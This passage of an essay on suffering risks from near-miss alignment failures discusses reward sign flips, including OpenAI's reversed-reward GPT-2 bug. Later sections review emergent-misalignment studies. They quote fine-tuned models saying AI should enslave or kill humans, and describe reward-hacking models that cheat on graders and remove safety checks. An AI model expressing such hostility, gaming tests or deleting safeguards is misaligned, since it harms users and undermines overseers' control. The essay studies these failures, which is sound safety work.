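The main opposing argument comes from Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* He imagines that an advanced civilisation might make "hedonium", computing hardware that produces as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and "dolorium", which does the same for pain. By default, he expects hedonium to produce as much pleasure per joule as dolorium produces pain. Both pleasure and pain may need connections to memory, decisions and conscious reflection, and he sees no reason for one to need more of these than the other.

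Everyday experience suggests that pain can be stronger than pleasure. Shulman's evolutionary explanation is that an animal loses far more descendants by dying than it gains by mating once, so selection may have made the pain of a deadly injury more intense than the pleasure of sex. Designers of artificial minds wouldn't have to copy that pattern. If H and D are equal, people who want the greatest total of pleasure minus pain need only expect somewhat more hedonium than dolorium, and Shulman thought even quite weak benevolence could be enough.

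A commenter doubted the symmetry, since far more physical states are deadly than healthy and horrific pain is much easier to induce than pleasure. Shulman answered that evolution had tied pain to injury and that an artificial mind needn't have the same link. The commenter replied that this might work only for minds cut off from the world. Satisfying a mind that cares about the outside world and has accurate information about it means putting that world in order, and there are far fewer ways to do that than to leave it in disorder.

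Knutsson (2017) objects that nobody has said what a unit of pleasure or pain is. He compares Shulman's question to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, which has no clear answer until someone defines "fearons" and "pridons". He also notes that the two materials could be equally efficient to run even if dolorium took fewer resources or less effort to invent. This difference matters for accidents because an AI might stumble on whichever material is easier to make.

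The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* questions why symmetry should be the default. On some Epicurean views, pleasure reaches its limit when all pain is gone, so agony has no positive counterpart. The reply adds that intense suffering seems to have helped animals survive, and might do the same for artificial minds in a competitive future. This is a reasonable worry about minds that evolve or compete, but Shulman's claim was about minds designed for pleasure.

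Shulman and Chi could both be right. Shulman wrote for people who think that pleasure is the only good, and for them the best future may be as simple to describe as the worst. Chi's readers think that value is complex, and they wouldn't regard a galaxy of hedonium as the best future even if it took no more resources to make than dolorium. So they can't rely on Shulman's argument to show that the best and worst futures are equally extreme.

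### What makes suffering easy to forbid

If suffering is simple to describe, developers will find it easier to forbid, but an AI could also more easily end up pursuing it by accident. Under a length-based prior, each bit removed from the definition of suffering doubles the probability that a random goal will refer to it. If the definition takes 50 bits, a goal of maximising suffering has a probability of about 9 × 10^−16, which is tiny but roughly 10^45 times the probability of a 200-bit −V.

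On these numbers, the simplicity helps more than it hurts. Developers who want to ban suffering can deliberately write a string of 50 bits, or 50,000, while a random draw will almost never produce even the 50-bit one. This is less reassuring for an AI that has learned about suffering from human writing, because the concept is then available for either a ban or a goal. Suffering as a by-product doesn't depend on the prior, because an AI can cause it without having a goal that refers to suffering.

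Yudkowsky raises a related objection to value learning. An AI that has enough information to identify V also has enough to identify the worst outcomes under V. He concludes that an early AI built for limited tasks shouldn't try to learn human values in general, and especially not the parts that identify fates worse than death. This conflicts with the idea of a ban on suffering, which requires an AI to recognise what Yudkowsky would rather it couldn't identify.

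That advice comes too late for language models, which have already read plenty of both kind and cruel writing and can predict either. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, named after the villainous double of a video-game hero, argues that this makes a chatbot's opposite easy to produce. It treats a chatbot's character as a list of traits with a number for each, such as +0.8 for polite and −0.7 for racist. Nearly all the information needed to specify the character is used to define the traits, and very little is used to set their signs. If a character had 1,000 traits, a randomly chosen pattern of signs would take about 1,000 bits to state, but one short instruction would reverse them all. Once the original character is specified, its exact opposite therefore takes much less extra information to specify than most other variants do.

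The essay also claims that training a model to have some property makes it easier to elicit the opposite. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* disputes this for simple properties when the training data already includes both the property and its opposite. For example, a model trained on thousands of rude letters can learn to be rude without being trained to be polite. If that is right, a model learns most of what it knows about what people dread during pretraining, and leaving human values out of its later training would remove little of that knowledge.

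## How an attempt at alignment could miss and cause suffering

A goal drawn at random will almost never be −V, but a system built to represent V would maximise −V if its ranking were reversed. Similarly, a satnav uses a map, the speed limits and a method for adding up journey times to find the fastest route to the airport, and reversing one comparison would make it find the slowest route instead.

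Most errors in such a system wouldn't reverse it. If a hardware fault changed one randomly chosen bit in a million-bit description of V, it would be much more likely to garble some detail about friendship than to swap best and worst. People's mistakes are less random. Machine-learning software usually minimises a number called a loss, so programmers who want to maximise a score put a minus sign in front of the score. Sometimes they leave the sign out or add one too many, and the software minimises the score instead.

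### SignFlip and MisconfiguredMinds

A near miss is an attempt at alignment that gets human values almost right and has a worse outcome because of it. Brian Tomasik notes on his website Reducing Suffering that the phrase means nearly the opposite in accident prevention, where it refers to an incident that hurt nobody but easily could have. He illustrates the alignment meaning with two imaginary cases.

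In SignFlip, an AI contains a perfect representation of V, and people tell it to maximise V. A cosmic ray then strikes its memory and reverses the sign, so the AI fills every galaxy it can reach with torment, which scores highest under −V. Tomasik calls this a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would deal with the cosmic ray. He worries slightly more about human mistakes, such as the minus signs he lost in college physics problems that he had otherwise solved correctly. Developers could guard against those with sanity checks, or by having independent teams specify the goal.

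His real-world parallel is an email that John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, received in 2016. It looked like a security warning from Google, and an aide asked the campaign's IT staff whether it was genuine. Charles Delavan replied that it was "legitimate" and advised changing the password immediately. Delavan later said that he had meant to type "illegitimate". The slip gave hackers access to the account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

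In MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the universe with as many happy creatures as possible. Its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it builds creatures with slightly abnormal brains, and many of them have severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. This is by-product harm, since the AI has no use for the misery and would build healthy minds if its idea of happiness were right. Tomasik expects far less suffering per mind than in SignFlip, where the AI searches for the worst experiences it can create. The total could still be vast, because the AI makes as many minds as it can. If each star supported 10^25 minds, an AI that got 99.9% of them right would still leave 10^22 in misery around each star.

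### The GPT-2 bug

Something like SignFlip has already happened on a small scale. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes an early use of RLHF at OpenAI. The researchers trained GPT-2, a language model that could already write passable English, to continue passages from books cheerfully. Workers saw a passage with four possible continuations and chose the most positive and happy one. The researchers instructed them to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive. A second network learned to predict the workers' choices, and its scores guided GPT-2's training.

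While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the reward. GPT-2 quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the passage it was continuing. The researchers described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output." They had been asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

The workers' ratings couldn't correct the problem, because they reached GPT-2 through the reversed reward. They may have made it worse. Writer, the pseudonymous maker of a video about the incident, points out that each low rating would have helped the scoring network recognise what people disliked, and the bug rewarded GPT-2 for producing it. Ziegler and colleagues suggest giving workers something like Toyota's Andon cord, which would let any of them stop a training run whether or not the reward was reversed.

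"Maximally bad" here means bad by the scoring network's standard. Explicit text ranked lowest because the instructions required it, even though a convincing threat or false medical advice could do much more harm than a lewd paragraph. The network's score was a crude proxy for what people value, and an optimiser that minimises such a proxy may not come close to minimising V. Tomasik makes the corresponding point that SignFlip leads to a worse outcome the more precisely people specify their values, because the AI can then aim more precisely at their minimum.

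### Why one reversal would have produced gibberish

The reward in the experiment had two parts:

R = r − β × D, where D = log(π / ρ)

Here *r* is the scoring network's score for a piece of text, π is the probability that the model in training writes that text, and ρ is the probability that the original model would have written it. D is therefore large for text that the model in training writes much more often than the original model would have, and β sets how heavily D counts. The second part penalises straying from ordinary English. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to sound positive without this penalty, it produced strings such as "easily easily easily".

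Reversing the whole of R would by itself turn the penalty into a bonus. The model would then do best by writing text that the original model would almost never have written, and nearly all such text is nonsense. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty inside R, so the penalty was reversed twice and worked as intended, while the workers' judgements were reversed only once.

The table shows how this works for three possible continuations, using invented numbers and a β of 0.1. The cheerful sentence has an *r* of 2 and a D of 3, the obscene one has −3 and 5, and the nonsense has 0 and 60. Training pushes the model toward the highest score in each row.

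| What the code reverses | Reward | Cheerful | Obscene | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | r − βD | 1.7 | −3.5 | −6 |
| The whole reward | −r + βD | −1.7 | 3.5 | 6 |
| The penalty only | r + βD | 2.3 | −2.5 | 6 |
| Both, as in the bug | −r − βD | −2.3 | 2.5 | −6 |

OpenAI has never published the faulty line. The writer thinks it plausible that someone deleted a minus sign from code that the program used in both places. Such slips are easy to make. Even the formula that Ziegler and colleagues published for training the scoring network lacks a minus sign, so a program that minimised it as written would teach the network to give the workers' favourite text the lowest score.

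In the second and third rows, the mistake destroys the model's competence, and a model that writes nonsense is harmless. The actual bug did not affect the part of the reward that kept GPT-2 fluent. Similarly, a powerful AI would be dangerous if an error reversed its goal but left its knowledge and ability to plan intact.

### Whether it could happen with a powerful system

In 2020 a forum user called Anirandis asked in *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* whether the GPT-2 case made it reasonable to worry about a similar error in an AI powerful enough to create fates worse than death.

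One participant thought the chance was close to zero because the AI would need a correct description of human values and an effective optimiser, with a fault in just one place. If the description were poor, a reversed AI would use people for fuel and building material. When someone objected that GPT-2 had gone wrong in exactly this way, the participant answered that GPT-2 was far from perfect and its output was nowhere near the worst possible.

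Another sceptic estimated a chance of under one in a million that an AI trained from scratch on a reversed goal would kill everyone before people noticed anything wrong. The sceptic argued that an AI that starts out knowing nothing can't resist its developers, so they would switch it off, as OpenAI did. The sceptic had made sign errors many times, and the system had just failed to learn. The sceptic would have given an even lower estimate if not for a general wariness of very small probabilities.

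Anirandis also asked Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, whether a reversed AI could pretend to be well behaved during training. According to Anirandis, Shah thought the error could plausibly survive training only if the system was already clever enough to think about hiding it.

A more worried participant first estimated the risk at about 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten, then lowered it to roughly 1 in 30,000 after hearing the sceptic's case. Some important AI might learn faster than expected, or the people in charge might be grossly negligent. Training might also skip the stage at which a misaligned AI is still too stupid to be dangerous. Both thought people would probably catch the error in time. A reply on the worried side suggested that another hour or so of checking the code could have prevented OpenAI's bug. The sceptic expected the same kind of bug to happen again but doubted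 it would affect the world much.

They also disagreed about how to treat such small probabilities. The sceptic compared the worry to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and threatens an unimaginably large harm. The sceptic would put the chance that a mugger was God at about one in a million, and still wouldn't pay. Someone replied that people have a separate reason to refuse muggers, which is that paying encourages threats. That reason doesn't apply to a software bug, because nobody is using the bug to demand anything.

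The sceptic's figure depends on the AI starting from nothing, but GPT-2 could already write when its training on human judgements began, and today's developers also start that training with a capable model. The sceptic accepted that a reversed sign was more plausible if people inserted a goal into an AI that already knew a lot about the world, but seriously doubted that AI would develop that way.

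A better reason to expect developers to notice a reversed reward is that it gives the highest scores to the worst behaviour. Training therefore makes that behaviour visible, as it did with GPT-2. An AI that hid its aims by behaving well would score badly, and further training would tend to change it.

An error introduced after training wouldn't show up so early. Anirandis came to worry more about such errors, and quotes an example from a forum writer called Gwern in which a programmer changes the meaning of a database setting without updating all the programs that read it, and a system that is still learning starts to minimise its target instead of maximising it. The possible harm depends on whether the AI still relies on a score. If a company used a scoring network to choose the best of sixteen answers from a well-behaved model, a reversed sign would give users the worst of the sixteen,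 which would probably just be poor. An AI that planned its actions by searching for a high score, or kept learning from one, could do much more damage.

Another answer in *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* doubted that a single network trained by reinforcement learning would ever run the world. If many systems depended on one another, a sign might flip in one of them, but that system could end up in control only if the others lacked even basic checks.

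Both probabilities rest on little evidence. GPT-2 is one known case among an unknown number of training runs, and it did no lasting damage. The sceptic's figure is also the probability of an AI killing everyone, which isn't the outcome Anirandis feared.

### When caring about suffering could backfire

Tomasik uses a calculation to show why even a tiny chance of a sign flip might matter. Let M be the most suffering the future could contain, and suppose that by default it will contain a fraction *s* of M. People then give a powerful AI a concern for suffering. If this works, there is no suffering. But with probability *p* the sign flips and the AI produces M.

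Expected suffering without the concern = s × M

Expected suffering with the concern = p × M

Giving the AI the concern increases expected suffering whenever *p*, the chance of a flip, is greater than *s*. Tomasik supposes that *s* might be one in a million. If *p* were 1 in 30,000, the concern would multiply expected suffering by about 33. If *p* were one in ten million, it would reduce expected suffering by nine-tenths.

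The result is so lopsided because there is far less suffering than there could be, so an AI could reduce it only slightly but increase it enormously. The same arithmetic favours taking the risk for someone who wants more of something rare. Most futures contain very few paperclips, so an AI that accidentally minimised them would eliminate hardly any, while one that maximised them would make an astronomical number. If the default future held a millionth of the possible paperclips, someone who wanted more of them should accept almost any chance, short of certainty, that the AI would minimise them instead.

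Tomasik calls his calculation simplistic, and its result changes a great deal with its assumptions. He gives one in a million only as an example of *s*, and if indifferent AIs would cause a lot of suffering anyway, *s* could be much larger. The calculation also assumes that a working concern prevents all suffering and that a reversed one produces the maximum. Suppose instead that the concern prevents a fraction *g* of the default suffering when it works, and that a flipped AI produces a fraction *f* of M. As long as *f* is much larger than *s*, the break-even chance of a flip is approximately

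p ≈ g × s / f

If the concern prevents only half the default suffering, the break-even chance falls to 1 in 2 million. If the AI's idea of suffering is so crude that reversing it produces only a thousandth of the maximum possible suffering, the break-even chance rises to 1 in 1,000.

The calculation also compares an AI that opposes suffering with one that has no such concern. But developers who want an AI to represent V would already give it some aversion to agony, so a flip would be disastrous anyway, and making the AI care more about suffering might add little to the danger. The argument is therefore stronger against adding a concern about suffering to an AI with a narrow, unrelated goal than against strengthening that concern in an AI that already represents V.

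Tomasik extends the worry to people who promote unusual moral views. Someone who persuades others that insects matter makes it more likely that a flipped AI would torment astronomical numbers of ants and cockroaches. Concern for cows might have a similar effect in MisconfiguredMinds. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human 85 billion. If the computation needed to simulate a brain scales with its number of neurons, an AI could simulate about 28 cows with the computation needed for one human. A botched universe of cows would then contain more suffering than a botched universe of people if a cow's experience matters more than 1/28 as much as a person's.

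No moral theory is safest against both errors. In SignFlip, the safest theory would be one that counts only happiness, because its worst outcome is a universe without happiness. A flipped AI would do much the same thing whether its original theory counted only suffering or both happiness and suffering, because those two theories have the same worst outcome. In MisconfiguredMinds, the safest theory would be one that counts only suffering, because an AI following it would have no reason to fill the universe with minds.

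Tomasik suspects that concern for suffering does a lot of good among people who can research these questions, but he is less sure about writing it explicitly into an AI.

### Risk that rises before it falls

Tomasik compares the danger of near misses to the Laffer curve, on which a tax raises no revenue at a rate of 0% or 100% and the most at some rate in between. With no alignment research at all, developers would build something like a paperclip maximiser, and the risk of a near miss would be about zero because nobody had aimed at human values. Perfect research would bring the risk back to zero. The risk must peak somewhere between these extremes, so whether a little more research raises or lowers it depends on which side of the peak developers are on.

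In a simple model, the risk of a flipped V rises and then falls as effort increases. Suppose effort runs from 0 to 1, and the chance that an AI ends up representing V equals the effort. The chance that such an AI has the sign of V flipped falls linearly from 10% to zero as effort increases. The risk of a flipped V is then 1.6% at an effort of 0.2, 2.5% at 0.5 and 1.6% at 0.8.

But effort isn't a single quantity, because teaching an AI what people value and checking the code for sign errors are different jobs. If developers put error-checking first, the chance of a reversal might already have fallen to 4% at an effort of 0.25, and the risk would be 1% instead of 1.9%. Tomasik similarly thinks that people who worry about near misses could achieve more by studying how to avoid them than by trying to change the total amount of alignment research.

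Nobody knows where present methods fall on the curve. A language model learns a lot about human values from its training text before anyone tries to align it, so current AI may already be some way from the left-hand end. The curve also covers only near misses. An AI at the left-hand end could cause suffering in other ways, and alignment research might reduce that suffering while making near misses more likely.

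### Whether near misses are worse overall

Tomasik isn't sure that near misses would cause more suffering than other failures. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might understand people well enough to avoid creating the very worst experiences, such as being tortured or eaten alive, whereas a paperclip maximiser would simulate creatures in agony if that were useful to it. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand what makes something able to feel, and so create far fewer feeling minds than a fully aligned AI would. But errors like SignFlip could be so terrible that they outweigh everything else, even if very unlikely.

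Near misses already happen among people. Some Buddhists buy captive animals to set them free, and the practice has become a business. One account describes organisations ordering birds in bulk from retailers while hunters waited to catch them again after the release. Hunters would not have trapped the birds for this purpose if nobody had cared about them. Tomasik presumes that concern for animals still prevents more suffering than it causes today, but he doubts that the same would necessarily be true of a powerful AI.

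People's values also change over time, but he thinks this is probably less dangerous than an AI whose values are slightly off, because human brains are much alike and basic instincts rule out the most extreme changes. It is hard to imagine most people wanting to create as much suffering as physics allows. But many Christians and Muslims have believed for centuries that a perfectly good God justly torments unbelievers for ever, so an AI that faithfully copied some people's values might cause immense suffering.

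## What fine-tuning experiments show about harmful goals in language models

The GPT-2 bug made a model offensive by reversing the judgements that guided its training. More recent experiments have made models hostile to people without such a reversal. Researchers did this by fine-tuning, which means training a working model further on a small, specialised set of examples. Fine-tuning a language model on bad examples of one narrow kind can make it harmful on many subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment.

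### The insecure code experiment

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues at Truthful AI, a non-profit research group, discovered the effect by accident and reported it in February 2025. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they collected 6,000 requests for code and paired each with an answer that contained a security hole. The answers didn't mention the holes, and nothing in the examples concerned AI's attitude to people. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o and several other models on these examples, then asked them unrelated questions.

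When a researcher asked for three philosophical thoughts, one model answered that AI should enslave humans and rule the world. When asked for a wish, it wrote, "I wish I could kill humans who are dangerous to me", and explained that this would keep it safe and let it function freely. Other answers praised the Nazis. Futurism reports that the fine-tuned GPT-4o expressed admiration for the AI in a Harlan Ellison story, which kills most of humanity and keeps five people alive to torture them forever.

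After the fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a few selected questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. Before it, the model almost never gave such answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model, was affected less, and GPT-4o mini gave no such answers unless the researchers asked it for code.

Betley's team also ran control experiments, which are described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Models trained on secure answers to the same requests stayed normal, as did models trained on the same insecure code when users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The insecure code alone therefore didn't seem to be enough to make a model misaligned. The team suggested that a model learns something about malice only when the answers are hard to explain without it, as when an assistant slips security holes into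 the work of someone who trusts it.

Removing a model's safeguards didn't have the same effect either. "Jailbroken" models, fine-tuned to comply with dangerous requests, gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often than the insecure-code model did. The insecure-code model, however, refused to provide a recipe for napalm.

### How near a harmful character may be

Under the length-based prior, a random goal is very unlikely to be malicious, but a language model has already learned about malice from human writing, so training may only have to turn that existing concept into a goal.

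In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested how much information about malice a model must receive in training to become generally misaligned. Fine-tuning on thousands of written answers might supply a lot, especially if another model wrote them under instructions to be wrong. The researchers therefore also used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. They rewarded o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for bad answers about code, health, law or car maintenance, and it became misaligned on other subjects too. Because a score contains no description of a malicious character, Wang and colleagues concluded that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already contains a representation of it.

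If they are right, K(malice | m) may be small for a trained model *m*, though nobody has measured it. The result also concerns malice in a loose sense rather than the exact ranking −V.

Misalignment may also take little training to reverse. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had become malicious after training on insecure code. After they trained it on 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on a similar amount of correct health advice reduced the figure to 0.5%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found almost immediate recovery at first, but traced much of it to differences in the length of the training answers. When the lengths were equalised, models repeatedly became misaligned and recovered.

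### Why a narrow lesson spreads

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine or bad advice in general, and both solutions fit the training examples equally well. Anna Soligo and colleagues argued at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026 that the general solution is easier to learn. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) summarises their evidence as showing that the general solution is more efficient and more stable. A model can learn the narrow solution, but according to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Soligo's team achieved this by adding a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far a model's predictions have moved from the original ones.

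Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution that ordinary training might reach without such a penalty. They fine-tuned one 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice several times, varying how the size of the training steps rose and fell. A run with a narrow solution would have fitted the financial examples at least as well as another run but behaved much better elsewhere. They found no convincing case of this, and the differences between runs shrank as they tested on more questions. This supports Soligo's argument only weakly, because all the runs may have reached the same solution even if a better one existed.

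If broad lessons are generally easier to learn, the tendency that spreads harmful behaviour from one field to others should also spread good behaviour. The recovery after training on health advice may be an example.

### A villain learned from human writing

That still leaves open why a model would learn to be bad in general, when writing insecure code has so little in common with praising the Nazis. Wang and colleagues think the connection is the wicked characters that the model learned to imitate in pretraining. On their account, these characters are likely to give bad answers, so training on such answers makes the model imitate them more, including their other habits.

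An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a model initially gives odds of 1,000 to 1 that it should write as a conscientious assistant and not as a villain, and a villain is ten times as likely as the assistant to hide a security hole. Each flawed answer multiplies the odds in the villain's favour by ten, so three answers make them even. An assistant who sabotages code but is otherwise kind would explain the answers just as well, but human writing contains few such people. Real training only loosely resembles this kind of inference.

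Wang and colleagues looked for the character inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. From 2.1 million features, they chose 1,000 that had become more active after fine-tuning and strengthened each one in turn. The "toxic persona" feature, which responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, had the strongest effect. Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Its activity also rose when only 5% of the training answers were bad, a level at which the usual test detected no misalignment. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some o3-mini models.

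In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did similar experiments on four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Strengthening a single feature made up to 62% of a normal model's answers misaligned. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

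*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) adds evidence that it matters who seems to be speaking. The experiment placed harmful answers in a model's prompt, without any training. About 26% to 28% of the model's replies to other questions were misaligned when the harmful answers appeared as demonstrations of how to answer, but none were when the same text appeared as a document. This fits the idea that the model imitates a character better than the idea that it absorbs whatever content it reads.

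Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, also attribute misalignment to character rather than mistaken content. They fine-tuned two open models on plainly malicious answers and compared them with models trained on merely incorrect advice. The models trained on malicious answers became much more misaligned, though their scores on a general knowledge test were almost unchanged. Training on incorrect advice lowered those scores but produced almost no misalignment.

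The comparison is weaker evidence than it appears because the model that wrote the malicious examples was instructed to show malicious intent. Training on them is therefore closer to teaching malice directly than to teaching one narrow fault. The near-zero result for incorrect advice also conflicts with what Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements inside the models are correlational, so they don't show that a character causes the behaviour.

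### Distance from the training data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) think that misbehaviour spreads after fine-tuning to questions that the model represents similarly to its training examples. They reject the idea that fine-tuning gives the model a general evil persona.

They took 822 questions that people had put to chatbots and that a malicious model could answer harmfully. Before any fine-tuning, they recorded the model's internal activity on each question and measured its distance from the average activity on the training examples:

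distance = 1 − cos(question, average training example)

The cosine is 1 when two patterns of activity point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. After fine-tuning, another AI scored how evil the answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and training set, the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, averaged −0.73 between a question's distance and the evilness of its answer. A value of −1 would mean that the nearest questions always got the most evil answers. For models without the fine-tuning, the correlation was about −0.07.

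The link is probably weaker for individual questions, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of questions at similar distances and reported the network layer that gave the best result. Still, the link appeared in every combination, and it explains why the style of the examples matters. When the researchers presented the same content as code instead of conversational advice, misalignment fell by about half on average.

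Researchers have also tested an earlier claim that misaligned models share one internal "misalignment direction", and that removing it makes them behave well. In a model called Olmo, training on bad medical advice and training on risky financial advice produced very similar directions (cosine 0.77), but the medical and insecure-code directions were almost orthogonal (cosine −0.04). The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%.

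Their case against the persona account rests on comparing the fine-tuned models with models that weren't fine-tuned but were told to be evil or shown eight evil answers. If fine-tuning simply switched a model to a general evil persona, all three methods should produce similar patterns. The table gives the correlation between distance and evilness for each method.

| Method | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Olmo-3.1-32B | Gemma-3-27B | Average |
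|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | −0.86 | −0.64 | −0.65 | −0.84 | −0.75 |
| Instruction to be evil | −0.08 | −0.28 | −0.66 | 0.69 | −0.08 |
| Eight evil examples | 0.23 | −0.01 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.43 |

The averages differ sharply, although Olmo behaved much the same after an instruction as after fine-tuning. The results count against a single persona that a model adopts in every situation. They are compatible with a persona that it adopts more readily in situations like those where it learned it, as a man might be a bully at work and gentle at home. Dubiński and colleagues describe their own findings in terms of such "conditional personas".

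The absence of a shared direction is harder to reconcile with the toxic persona Wang found, which became active after training on both code and advice. But Wang studied GPT-4o, while Li's team used other models and another way of finding directions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) calls the explanation of emergent misalignment contested, because each account rests on different models, data and training methods, so nobody has tested them against one another.

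### What the percentages measure

Most of these studies use an AI judge to decide which answers are misaligned, and the judge affects the result. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers in several ways and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on unpopular but harmless tastes in art and music, after which 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. Fine-tuning on toilet humour gave a rate of 4.52%. These rates aren't directly comparable with the original 5.9% because the model and scoring differed, but they suggest that unusual training data can damage a model's good behaviour even when the data isn't malicious.

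Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't seem to cause misalignment. Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models on 13 harmful training sets, using 3,202 questions. Almost all the sets had a control with the same requests but good answers, and the controls produced almost no misalignment. Their benchmark scores hostility to people separately from other faults, such as deception and dangerous advice, and models with nearly equal overall misalignment rates sometimes had very different faults. Wang and colleagues had already seen a similar difference between models trained on insecure code, which talked more about wanting control, and models trained on bad advice, which more often gave users advice that could hurt them. A single overall rate can therefore hide whether a model is hostile to humanity or gives bad medical advice.

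It is also unclear how often real training would cause broad misalignment. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on real human mistakes, fewer than 1% of its answers were misaligned as long as it remained coherent. But Zhang and colleagues found broad misalignment after training on people's answers to chemistry questions, and the most down-voted answers caused more of it than the most up-voted ones.

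Low rates on standard tests can be misleading too. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and newer models on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. Even with 90% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the questions came in a code-like format similar to the training data, the rate was 25% for GPT-4o and 43% for GPT-4.1. Further training on 10,000 good examples greatly reduced the problem in GPT-4o, but the rate in the code-like format was still 0.41%, about ten times the rate without that format.

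The legitimate-purpose control had the same weakness. GPT-4.1 models trained on it behaved well on ordinary questions but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question resembled their training data. For GPT-4o, the rate was 0.3%. Giving the training data an apparently legitimate purpose may therefore limit where misalignment appears without always preventing it.

### How far a villain is from −V

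A model that talks like a villain isn't an optimiser for −V. It has no ranking of all outcomes, and the preferences it expresses come from stories. A tyrant who enslaves humanity wants people alive and obedient, whereas −V ranks highest whatever people would find worst. In the output that expressed a wish to kill dangerous humans, the stated reason was the model's own safety, so the killing was a means to another end. Ellison's torturer is much closer to −V, but praising a fictional character is very different from building a torture chamber.

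The models were also inconsistent. Most of their answers were normal, and Evans told Quanta Magazine, "They're not coherent." Suppose a model chose harmfully 20% of the time at each step of a ten-step plan, independently of the other steps. It would choose harmfully at all ten steps about once in ten million attempts. A goal that comes and goes like this can't direct a long project. But the model would make at least one harmful choice in 89% of attempts, and one could be enough for a disaster if it were irreversible. The steps of a real plan also aren't independent, because a language model continues from what it has already written and may keep choosing harmfully once it has started.

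These experiments mainly tested what models wrote in short conversations. They offer little evidence that a malicious character would survive the training that makes an AI good at long projects, or that it would keep pursuing the same goals if it gained power.

Even so, these experiments weaken the argument that a misaligned AI will probably be indifferent to people because most possible goals have nothing to do with them. Language models learn from text full of people and their quarrels, and when their training goes wrong, they can become hostile to people. Counting possible goals therefore can't show that deliberate cruelty is negligibly rare in systems built from language models. A powerful AI with stable sadistic goals could cause suffering on an astronomical scale (an s-risk), even if those goals were crude. Such cruelty is still plausibly much less likely than indifference, but that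 depends on how developers train the systems.

### Training that rewards cheating

Few developers would deliberately train a model on sabotaged code, but many accidentally reward cheating. Wang and colleagues studied a version of o3-mini that learned to cheat on programming tasks because its grader was too weak to detect it. By the end of training, the model cheated about 80% of the time, while the same model trained with a stricter grader rarely tried to. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating.

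Both models scored 0% on the test for malice. But they more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools they didn't have, and they were more likely to remove safety checks that got in the way of their task. A model can delete a safeguard to improve efficiency without any ill will toward the people the safeguard protects. However, the toxic persona feature became somewhat more active in the GPT-4o model, so cheating may have some connection to malice.

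Anthropic researchers later reported, in 2025, that models that learned to cheat on the company's real training tasks also became misaligned in other ways. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) followed this up at the UK's AI Security Institute. They saw some of the same effect outside a company's own training, as the title of their paper, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, suggests. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic substantially reduced the problem by telling models during training that cheating was acceptable. If so, what a model learns from cheating depends partly on whether the cheating looks like misconduct.

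Changing a model's general beliefs about cheating seems to work less well. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training a model on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as compatible with being a good assistant, and then rewarding it for cheating on coding problems. The documents didn't prevent wider misalignment.

The kind of failure to expect may therefore depend on the kind of training. Training a model on bad examples written by others can bring out a character hostile to people. Rewarding a model for results, however it gets them, seems more likely to produce one that deceives people or removes safeguards when that helps it succeed. Such a model is much closer to the indifferent optimiser of the older arguments. Developers now rely heavily on rewarding results to make AI agents capable, so the indifferent optimiser remains a serious possibility even though language models learn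 from human writing.

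## Whether an indifferent optimiser would kill people or spare them

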